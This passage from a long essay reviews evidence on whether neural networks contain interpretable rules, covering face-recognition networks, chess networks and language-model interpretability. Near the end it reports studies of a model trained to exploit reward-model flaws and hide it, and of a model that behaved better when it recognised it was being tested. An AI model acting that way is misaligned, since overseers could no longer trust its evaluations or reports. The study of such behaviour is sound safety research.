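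Grokking is harder to reconcile with Hasson and colleagues' view. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a process in which a model seems for a long time only to memorise its training data, then abruptly begins to succeed on new cases. The model's internal complexity, measured for instance by the length of its shortest description, typically falls at the same moment.

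Addition on a clock face shows why the two changes could happen together. There are 144 pairs of hours to add, and a network that memorises 100 of them has to store 100 answers and still can't add the other 44. A procedure for counting round the clock takes less space and works for all 144. If training keeps rewarding smaller weights after the network has learned the examples, the network may eventually replace the stored answers with the procedure.

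Hasson and colleagues could reply that the missing 44 pairs come from the same densely sampled table as the others, so the network has only filled gaps. They would be right, and learning a 12-hour clock may not help it with a 24-hour one. But they also make the stronger claim that a rule inside a network is a by-product the network doesn't use, and a network that drops its memorised cases and then begins to answer new ones is probably using something more compact. Researchers have to intervene on the network's activity to show that it uses a particular rule, because a drop in complexity doesn't prove this.

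### Glass boxes that nobody can read

Hasson and colleagues quote a line from Richard Feynman's blackboard: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." By that standard, engineers already understand the networks they build. Hasson and colleagues want to explain the brain in the same way, by its architecture, learning rule and objective.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a similar recommendation but are more candid about how hard trained networks are to understand. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, to define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know grasps how it tells a cat from a dog. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study learning and development. This supports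 the glass-box argument's advice but contradicts its claim that networks aren't opaque.

Lillicrap and Kording are pessimistic because they think some knowledge can't be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out a lot that would improve play. Everyday knowledge may be even harder to compress. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones, and no short principle implies all of this. Lillicrap and Kording add that engineers could not readily shrink networks for ImageNet below about 100,000 weights, and even these small versions are unreadable.

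This is a good argument against expecting a short description of everything a network has learned, but it is less convincing about how the network uses that information. A dictionary can't be condensed to a page, yet one sentence can explain how to look up a word. A network might likewise store a huge number of unrelated facts and retrieve them by a procedure that people can describe.

The idea that full access to a system isn't the same as understanding it is older than both papers. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) pointed out that scientists know an artificial network's connections, the activity of each neuron, its learning rule and its entire training history, yet still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

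In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip from early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on it (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) and disabled one transistor at a time to see whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game happens to need, so a careless investigator could wrongly conclude that one of them is specific to *Donkey Kong*.

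Hasson and colleagues cite this study to support their view that examining a network's internal layers can mislead. It does support that view, and it is a good reason for caution about interventions, but it also undermines their argument in two ways. First, the chip has a readable design of registers, adders and logic gates, and the standard methods missed it. A failure to find readable rules in a brain or a network is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Second, Jonas and Kording suggest that their results would have been more meaningful if the chip had performed a single mathematical operation over and over, which is the kind of controlled experiment that Hasson and colleagues want their field to rely on less.

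Knowing the recipe also isn't enough to know what a particular network has learned, since Breiman got 32 different solutions from one recipe. Anyone with the weights can run a network on a photograph and see its answer, but they are only observing how the network behaves.

### Evolution as a model of explanation

Hasson and colleagues expect this objection and respond by asking whether being unable to predict next year's beetles means we don't understand evolution. We can't use Darwin's theory to predict what life will look like in a million years, or what form an animal would take on another planet. They compare evolution to learning, and neither process requires anyone to understand the problem being solved. In their comparison, varied offspring correspond to varied experience, inheritance to lasting changes in synapses, natural selection to the objective, and generations to repeated examples.

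The analogy is strongest as a warning against seeing design where there was only fitting, but it is less exact in other respects. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism, while network training calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error. Producing surplus offspring is also quite different from collecting surplus data about the environment.

More importantly, biologists don't rely on natural selection alone. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes, while optics and anatomy explain how an eye focuses and why some people need glasses. Optometrists get little help from the first explanation. Similarly, the recipe would explain why networks exist and have their general abilities, and looking inside them would explain particular successes and failures. The analogy doesn't show that the second kind of explanation is impossible or unnecessary.

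For the theory to hold, brains must also receive enough data. Hasson and colleagues estimate that brains have about 300 million adjustable connections in each cubic millimetre of cortex and over 100 trillion in all, but data are scarcer. They cite an estimate that a child hears several million words a year, whereas GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or nearly seven billion words at six bytes per word. A child who heard five million words a year would need more than 1,300 years to hear that many.

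They reply that children also see, touch, act and receive corrections from other people, and that evolution has tuned their brains in advance. This is plausible, but the more evolution contributes, the smaller the contribution of dense experience. Lillicrap and Kording put the genome's capacity at no more than six billion bits, far too few to list the brain's 100 trillion connections one by one. What the genome passes on must be much more compact, and it could include some of the built-in structure that Hasson and colleagues hope to do without.

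### The limit at abstract thought

Hasson and colleagues apply direct fit mainly to the fast, automatic abilities that psychologists call System 1, such as recognising a face or following a sentence, and don't claim that it explains all thinking. System 2 is slow, deliberate thought, which lets people look for general rules and use them in situations unlike any they have met. In 2020, Hasson and colleagues wrote that mathematics and logic "seem out of reach" for direct-fit models. They added that nobody knew how far System 2 goes beyond System 1, and that networks were already learning to do some calculus.

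The boundary has since moved a long way. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving open problems in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra worked out private games without instructions. Both are trained neural networks, so the statement about mathematics no longer holds as written.

It is less clear whether this supports the theory. The new models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some of these steps are explicit rules, like those in Astra's program for the maze game. Hasson and colleagues had said that System 2 must somehow arise from System 1 because it has no other possible source, and a network that learns by fitting data and then writes such a program matches that description well. But this also suggests that explicit rules remain useful on hard problems, even for a system that had to discover them itself.

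A defender of direct fit could say that training data now densely covers the individual steps of reasoning, so a model can reach a new theorem by combining many familiar steps. That may well be partly true. But if every new combination of familiar steps counts as inside the interpolation zone, the zone includes most of mathematics, and we can no longer use the theory to predict where a model will fail.

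## What is found inside face-recognition and game-playing networks

According to Hasson and colleagues, a direct-fit network need not contain anything interpretable, and anything in it that looks like a rule is probably a by-product of fitting. Face-recognition networks and chess programs are good tests of this claim because nobody specified which features they should compute.

### Identity, sex and viewpoint in one embedding

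In *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) examined a 101-layer face-recognition network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. Its embedding has 512 numbers, each the activity of one unit. The researchers ran a separate set of 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people through the network, discarded units at random, and tested how well the remaining units told people apart.

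The researchers measured the chance that two random photographs of the same person get a higher similarity score than two random photographs of different people. Guessing gives 0.5. Using all 512 units gave almost 1.0, using four gave 0.80, and using two gave 0.72. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported 0.95 for 16 units, or 3% of the total.

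This is a lenient measure. At 0.95, a true match would on average score below 5% of strangers, or half a million people in a database of ten million faces. Still, so few units, chosen at random, hold a remarkable amount of information about identity. 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were weaker than 0.17, so the units are not near-copies of one another. Each carries a somewhat different cue, much as either the tail or the snout is enough to recognise a dog.

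Parde and colleagues also measured how much of a single unit's variation each property explains, and trained probes to predict sex and viewpoint from all 512 units together.

| Property | Average share of one unit's variation | Accuracy with all 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | almost perfect matching |
| Sex | 0.45% | 91.1% correct |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | within 7.35 degrees |

The identity figure is somewhat inflated because, with only about six photographs per person, a unit that responded at random would score about 16%. Correcting for this lowers the average to about 63%, which is still far above the figures for sex and viewpoint. An investigator who recorded from one unit at a time would conclude that the network had discarded sex and viewpoint, yet the probe for sex did far better than the 57% that comes from always answering "male". Viewpoint is spread across so many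 units that its probe fell to chance with 32 of them.

Parde and colleagues found that every unit in a face-recognition network mixed information about identity, sex and viewpoint. The three were easier to separate after principal component analysis, which rotates the embedding so that the first new axis follows the direction in which the embeddings vary most, the second follows the next most variable direction, and so on. Identity information lay mainly in the first 150 axes, sex mainly between 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. Parde and colleagues also describe earlier work on another face network, which grouped photographs first by person, then by lighting, then by the angle of the head.

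The training objective explains why the original units are so hard to read. FaceNet's triplet loss, for example, depends only on distances between embeddings, and a rotation $R$ leaves all distances unchanged:

$$\|R f(p) - R f(q)\| = \|f(p) - f(q)\|$$

An embedding whose first number tracks sex and whose second tracks viewpoint therefore has the same loss as one in which every number is a mixture of both. Parde and colleagues trained their network to identify the person in each photograph instead of comparing trios of photographs, but much the same reasoning applies, since the layer after the embedding can undo a rotation. They conclude that training is very unlikely to produce readable units by chance.

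They present this as support for Hasson and colleagues. They also repeated the analysis on a network with a different architecture and got the same results, as the direct-fit theory predicts for any network with enough capacity. In *Face Recognition by Humans and Machines*, a review of this line of work, O'Toole and Castillo (2021) go further and conclude that people can't understand high-level visual representations in terms of interpretable features. The review also reports that face networks retain structured information about identity, demographics, appearance, social traits and expression.

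Those two conclusions are compatible if a feature has to belong to a single unit. If a direction can also be a feature, sex and viewpoint are interpretable features of this network. But O'Toole and Castillo's pessimism still seems right for identity. Two women of the same age, photographed from the same angle, differ along the first 150 or so axes, and nobody has named what those axes measure. The properties that researchers can name most easily are mostly ones the network wasn't trained to output.

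### Whether a face network uses what a probe can read

Parde and colleagues intervened on the identity code by deleting units, but they studied sex and viewpoint only with probes. They didn't remove the direction for either one to see whether the network then matched faces differently, so the direct-fit reply that such information is only a by-product could still be correct.

*Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (Hancock, Somai and Mileva, 2020) offers a hint that the reply is correct for sex. Hancock and colleagues tested six commercial face-recognition networks on pairs of photographs in which they had altered one to make the person look like a different sex or race. The networks matched some pairs that people would not. The best networks, which were almost perfect on ordinary face-matching tests, did this most often. Apparent sex evidently counted for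 much less in their decisions than it does in ours. But Hancock and colleagues didn't examine the networks' internals, so their results don't show whether a probe would have found sex represented there.

Other nameable properties do affect the result. *Modeling biological face recognition with deep convolutional neural networks* (Van Dyck and Gruber, 2022) reviews an experiment by Abudarham and colleagues on features that people rely on to recognise a face, such as eye shape, eyebrow thickness and lip thickness. The experimenters altered either these features or less important ones, then measured how much each network's representation of the face changed. Networks trained to identify faces depended on the same features as people, but networks trained only on objects did not.

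This experiment changes the photograph rather than the activity inside the network. It shows that thicker eyebrows change the embedding, which a probe can't show, but it doesn't show that any part of the network represents eyebrows.

### A network that separates faces from objects

Researchers have also found interpretable structure on a larger scale. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one network to recognise both faces and objects. The training photographs showed more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object, "from chairs to cheeseburgers" (Michalowski, 2022, in a news article about the study, *An optimized solution for face recognition*). The network had to name each person or object, and nothing in the training marked faces as a separate category.

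Dobs and colleagues then looked for units that mattered more to face recognition than to object recognition, or the reverse. They ranked the units in each layer by how much removing them hurt the network's performance on each task, and removed the highest-ranked ones. In the early layers, both tasks depended on much the same units. In the later layers, removing the units ranked highest for one task mainly damaged that task. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

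A unit's preference for faces is weak evidence by itself that a network uses the unit to recognise them. Van Dyck and Gruber report that face-selective units appear even in untrained networks with random weights. Dobs and colleagues provided stronger evidence by removing a network's face units, which showed that the network depended on them to recognise faces.

They didn't show what the face units compute. Like the transistors in Jonas and Kording's study that stopped only some games when disabled, the face units might perform a general operation, such as comparing very similar shapes, that is needed to recognise individuals but not to tell a chair from a cheeseburger. Some evidence supports this. People and face networks are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces, and van Dyck and Gruber describe networks that became just as bad with upside-down objects after they were trained to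 tell individual objects apart.

The study counts against the expectation that a direct-fit network will be a uniform tangle, because the network's parts have jobs that people can describe. But Kanwisher, one of its researchers, explains the division in the way Hasson and colleagues would recommend. She thinks brains and networks both separate faces from objects because an optimised solution to the task does so. This explanation comes from the objective and doesn't require anyone to interpret the units, although researchers had to remove parts of the network to discover the division.

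### Single face cells in monkeys

Parde and colleagues suggest that neurons in high-level visual areas might be like the units in their network, each of which mixes many properties and has no clear meaning of its own. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tested a different possibility, using a network whose objective does favour readable units.

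This network, called a beta-variational autoencoder, squeezes each photograph through a small number of units and tries to rebuild the photograph from them. In simplified form, training reduces

$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \times \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty encourages each unit to vary independently of the others. A larger $\beta$ strengthens this pressure. Rotating the units is no longer free, since a mixture of smile and age in one unit and another mixture of the two in the next would usually not be independent. Nobody labels the photographs or tells the network what the units should mean.

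After training on 2,100 faces, the network had 11 active units. To find out what a unit encoded, Higgins and colleagues varied it while holding the others fixed and generated the resulting faces. They then asked 300 people to choose a label from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of the raters chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8% by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% for the least clear unit to 70.5% for the clearest.

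Higgins and colleagues then compared these units with 159 neurons in a face area of the macaque brain, recorded while monkeys looked at the same faces. They predicted each neuron's firing rate from all the units in the model and calculated an alignment score, which is high when the prediction relies mostly on a single unit. The beta-variational autoencoder scored higher than every alternative, including a large face-recognition network and a hand-built model of facial shape and appearance. Its scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of equally small groups of real neurons. Among 400 versions of the network, those that separated the factors better also matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

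Higgins and colleagues also tested rotation directly by replacing the recorded neurons with artificial ones, each a weighted mixture of the real responses. The alignment scores fell almost to the level of a random baseline, whereas mixing should have made little difference if the axes of the neural code were arbitrary. Individual cells in this area of the brain therefore seem to matter in a way that individual units in Parde and colleagues' network don't.

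That finding counts against the idea that single neurons must be unreadable because brains learn by fitting data. Brains may still learn that way, since the beta-variational autoencoder also learned by fitting. The finding is weaker evidence about high-performing systems, because Higgins and colleagues chose this network for how it represents faces, not for how well it identifies people. The comparison is also correlational. Nobody silenced or stimulated the cell that tracked smiling, so we don't know whether the monkey uses it to perceive a smile.

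*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) applied a similar model to human brain scans. Raters could interpret most of the model's dimensions, and the dimensions predicted brain activity well. But each point in a scan combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, so scans can't confirm the one-to-one match between dimensions and neurons that Higgins and colleagues found in monkeys.

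### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess players have names for hundreds of ideas, such as king safety or a passed pawn, and a program can calculate many of them from any position, so researchers can look for these concepts inside a network. McGrath and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for such concepts on AlphaZero's internal activity at successive stages of its training. AlphaZero was not trained on human games, and its objective did not reward playing or representing chess as people do. Even so, the probes could predict many human concepts accurately by the end of training.

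A probe's success means less in chess than it seems to. Material, for instance, is usually the sum

$$9Q + 5R + 3B + 3N + P$$

where each letter counts a player's queens, rooks, bishops, knights or pawns. This is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so a probe attached to AlphaZero's input could read it with no help from the network. The more informative concepts are those that become easier to predict in deeper layers or later in training, because the network must have done some work to make them available.

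McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts became predictable from AlphaZero's activity around the stage of training when its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. They supported this with an expert's assessment of how its style changed, and with a separate search of its activity that found several human-interpretable factors without starting from a list of concepts. This evidence makes it harder to dismiss the concepts as artifacts of the probes.

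The direct-fit reply is still a serious objection to the probing results. Material and king safety help determine who wins, so almost any network that predicts winners will have activity that correlates with them. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem with probing, and their study is best read as evidence that human concepts are present in the network.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

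A probe can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people lack. They found that AlphaZero's representations of its own games contained features absent from its representations of human games. They then used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, and searched the network's activity for directions that might represent new concepts.

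The search relied on comparisons between good and bad continuations. From a given position, let $z^+$ be the network's activity for a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and $z^-$ its activity for a worse one. A candidate concept is a direction $v$ that satisfies

$$v \cdot z^+ \ge v \cdot z^-$$

for as many such pairs as possible, while using few of the network's units. This doesn't require a name for the concept. Schut and colleagues kept candidates that another network could learn from examples and that human games didn't already express well.

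The researchers presented the remaining concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters through prototypes, positions that illustrate a concept especially clearly. Each player first tried some positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices in others, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better after studying.

That is encouraging, but four players is a very small sample. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. All the players studied the concepts, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much they would have improved just by getting used to this kind of puzzle. Success on new positions also doesn't prove that a grandmaster had learned the concept that the direction $v$ represents, especially since one plan can involve several concepts.

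Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero and the players have different aims. AlphaZero is trained to assess positions accurately, assuming both sides will play perfectly. A grandmaster wants to beat a particular person within a few hours, so a move that AlphaZero rates highly may be impractical for someone who has to defend the resulting position.

The study still bears on the explanation claim. If the result holds up with more players, part of what made AlphaZero superhuman was unfamiliar to people but not beyond their understanding. Hasson and colleagues could accept that and still deny that AlphaZero's strength depends on a few teachable ideas. Teaching those ideas to people can't settle the disagreement, because a student can learn something useful from a pattern the network doesn't rely on.

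### Look-ahead inside Leela

The clearest answer to the direct-fit reply comes from another chess program, Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program that explores possible continuations move by move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network alone, which takes in a position and assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass. The network could in principle do this purely by matching patterns, since the search program already looks ahead.

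Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that the network solves. Each puzzle has one clearly best line of play, and its first move is hard to justify without considering what follows. A typical example is a sacrifice that wins back more material two moves later. Their main method was activation patching. The network keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer works, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run. If the network no longer favoured the right move, that square's activations must have contributed to the choice.

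They measured the damage in log-odds. If the network gives the right move a probability $p$, its log-odds are

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, a drop from 90% to 50% reduces the log-odds by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Most squares had little effect, but the squares where later moves in the solution would land had an unusually large one.

Some of the network's attention heads, which pass information between squares, carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Disabling these heads made the network worse at finding the right move. A simple probe also predicted the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The probe alone would not show that the network uses this information, but the patching and the disabled heads show that information about future moves affects the current one.

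The by-product reply fails for these puzzles, because training by fit produced something that people can describe and that the network uses. Jenner and colleagues call this "an existence proof of complex algorithmic mechanisms in neural networks" that nobody trained to demonstrate such mechanisms. The stronger version of the reply, that a network can't use a rule to go beyond its examples, is harder to test here. Leela has trained on a vast number of positions, and the interventions don't show whether its look-ahead would work in positions unlike any of them.

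Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the network computes future moves. They examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't establish whether the network compares alternatives as a search program would. They also picked puzzles that favour look-ahead, and chess itself may reward look-ahead more than most tasks do.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms at different distances. He also found evidence that it considers several lines of play. But how it looks ahead varies a lot between positions, so there may be no short description that covers them all.

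*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move appears partway through the network but another move ranks higher by the final layer, and Leela plays that instead. Look-ahead may fail in these positions, or it may work normally and something later in the network may override it.

To decide between them, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on the forgotten puzzles. The right move usually keeps some probability even when the network ranks another move higher. If that probability comes from look-ahead, disrupting look-ahead should reduce it further. The study concludes that look-ahead does operate in these puzzles, but that learned priors override it, meaning the network's general tendency to favor moves that tend to be good in similar positions.

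A researcher who had found the look-ahead mechanism and confirmed it by intervention could therefore still have predicted the wrong move. To predict Leela's play in an unfamiliar position, she would also need to know when its general preferences override the look-ahead, and the part of the network that determines this looks most like direct fit.

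## What is found inside language models

Researchers can examine Leela's activity square by square and look for ideas that chess players have already named. Researchers who study language models have neither advantage. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and almost anything people write about could matter to the prediction.

The obvious place to start is the single neuron. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads a list of numbers $h$ for every token and adds something to it. Part of what it adds comes from neurons. Each neuron computes one activation $a_i$ from the list, then adds that multiple of its own fixed vector $v_i$:

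$$h' = h + a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_nv_n$$

A researcher can therefore ask which texts make $a_i$ large, or what adding $v_i$ does to the prediction. The answers can differ a lot.

The design of transformers gave some reason to expect readable neurons in language models. Each neuron in a transformer layer applies a nonlinear function to its own sum of inputs, and mixing these sums across neurons first would change the result. The layer's output therefore depends on which neuron does what. In FaceNet, by contrast, rotating the embedding leaves the loss unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour any particular set of axes.

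### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

The first results were discouraging because some neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

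OpenAI tried to measure the problem in 2023 by having GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 that Hasson and colleagues discussed. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and OpenAI scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

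The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons and five concepts. The five directions can point to the corners of a pentagon, with "dog" at 0 degrees, "apple" at 72 and "heart" at 144. To check for a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching component of that concept's direction and adds the results. When only "dog" is active, its reading is 1 and the highest other reading is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer.

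If "dog" and "heart" are active together, their sum points at 72 degrees with a length of 0.62. The reading for "apple" is then 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" each get 0.19, so the network wrongly represents an apple. Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. It also works much better with more neurons. Two random directions among 1,000 neurons typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, so the network can represent far more than 1,000 concepts with little interference.

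If this is right, an unreadable neuron is weak evidence that the network lacks readable features, because the investigator has looked along the wrong directions. She needs to find the right ones without knowing in advance what they represent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions by learning to rewrite the model's activity. Its encoder turns the activity $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activity:

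$$z = \max(0,\ W h + b), \qquad \hat h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are adjustable, and each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature. Training reduces

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it expensive to use many features at once.

Suppose that $h = (3, 4)$ and that the autoencoder has three features of length one, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. It can rebuild $h$ exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first solution costs 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favours the second. (A strength of 4.95 is slightly cheaper still, at 0.4975, so the penalty also makes the reconstruction a little wrong.)

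The example also shows a weakness. Suppose the first direction stands for "red", the second for "round" and the third for "red and round". If red things in the data are usually round, the autoencoder may learn the combined feature instead of the separate ones, even if the model's later layers use redness and roundness separately. Because $L$ does not depend on what later layers do, a researcher still has to intervene to find out whether the model uses a feature.

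Anthropic first applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and found thousands of features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. By 2024 it had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of features, including ones for cities, people, chemical elements and programming syntax. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) describes the features near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which included features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*. At least some of these features affected what the model wrote, because its answers changed when Anthropic amplified or suppressed them.

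But Anthropic didn't know how many features it had missed. It said finding them all might take more computing power than it took to train the model.

The reconstructions also lost a lot of information that the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a researcher replaces the activity at one layer of a language model with a good autoencoder's reconstruction, the model typically predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was informal, but it is a strong reason not to treat a list of features as a complete account of the model.

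### One computation traced from start to finish

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using circuit tracing, a method that traces which features contributed to which others for one particular prompt. The method relies on a variant of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the model's neurons compute, instead of only re-expressing their activity.

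Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", which it could have done simply by having learned that Dallas and Austin go together. They found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". To test this, they replaced the Texas features with features for California taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step. They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model had a remembered association as well as a two-step procedure.

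They also found planning in poetry. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" became active before it wrote the first word of the line. When they suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic describes this as deciding what to say several tokens ahead. It resembles the look-ahead inside Leela, and researchers confirmed both by changing the network's activity.

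These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that a rule inside a direct-fit network is an unused by-product, but they don't show how much of the model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues chose their prompts partly because the method worked on them, and said it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model may handle the remaining prompts with equally clear procedures that the method missed, or in ways that people can't describe briefly.

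### An audit with a known answer

Researchers usually have no known answer against which to check an account of a model's internals. Marks and colleagues (2025) created one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by training a model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about invented flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One document claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws and to avoid revealing this. The model also exploited others that this later training hadn't covered.

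Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

The result suggests that access to a model's internals and history is valuable, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks. If one team was bound to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams could also search the training documents, and they combined sparse autoencoders with ordinary questioning and data analysis, so the comparison doesn't show what the autoencoders added. Knowledge of the training data, which is the kind of understanding Hasson and colleagues recommend, may explain much of their success.

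Developers have also begun to use internal evidence when they assess models for release. Anthropic's 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to artificial or test-like situations and found that misbehaviour increased in some cases. The original score was accurate, but only an intervention could show that it depended partly on these representations. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Anthropic now also uses internal evidence in everyday operation, running probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

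### Simpler methods that did better

Those guardrails use probes, which don't require a sparse autoencoder or a catalogue of features. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe, fitted directly to the model's activity, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that weren't in its training examples. A single autoencoder feature didn't fit the training examples well. A probe that combined about twenty features fitted them and worked on similar new requests, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

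AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, tested two uses of features on Google's Gemma 2 models, detecting a concept in text and steering the model towards a concept as it wrote. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than every method that changed its internal activity. The best detection method was a very old one, which uses as its direction the difference between the model's average activity on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

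In another experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Common interpretability scores often failed to distinguish the features of these transformers from those of trained ones. Text has a lot of structure, and random weights may preserve much of it, so an autoencoder can find a clear feature for a particular word even when the model has learned nothing. Some features of the trained models did clearly reflect learned computation. But researchers who report that most of their features are interpretable should first report how many interpretable features they find in a model with random weights.

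*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a field that had lost its early confidence by 2026. Teams mapping the same model had reported different features. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring or seemingly unrelated text.

These failures are evidence against one method of finding features more than against features in general. DeepMind's probe worked because the model's activity represented harmful intent in a form that was easy to read. The probe was also trained on labelled examples of harmful intent. An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for can't label examples of it, so a list of candidate features may still help her. The steering results are a bigger problem for the case for interpretability, because they suggest that understanding a model often doesn't help a person control it.

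### The dispute over clean neurons

Doubts about whether sparse autoencoders were a reliable substitute for neurons gave researchers a reason to look at neurons again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and Wu, who had also worked on AxBench, and their colleagues found that neurons did as well as autoencoder features at explaining a model's behaviour with few parts. On the question about cities, states and capitals, they found small groups of neurons that carried out individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state.

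In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to another counts as two poles. Cammarata, who helped introduce the superposition hypothesis and started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project, now thinks the field misread its evidence.

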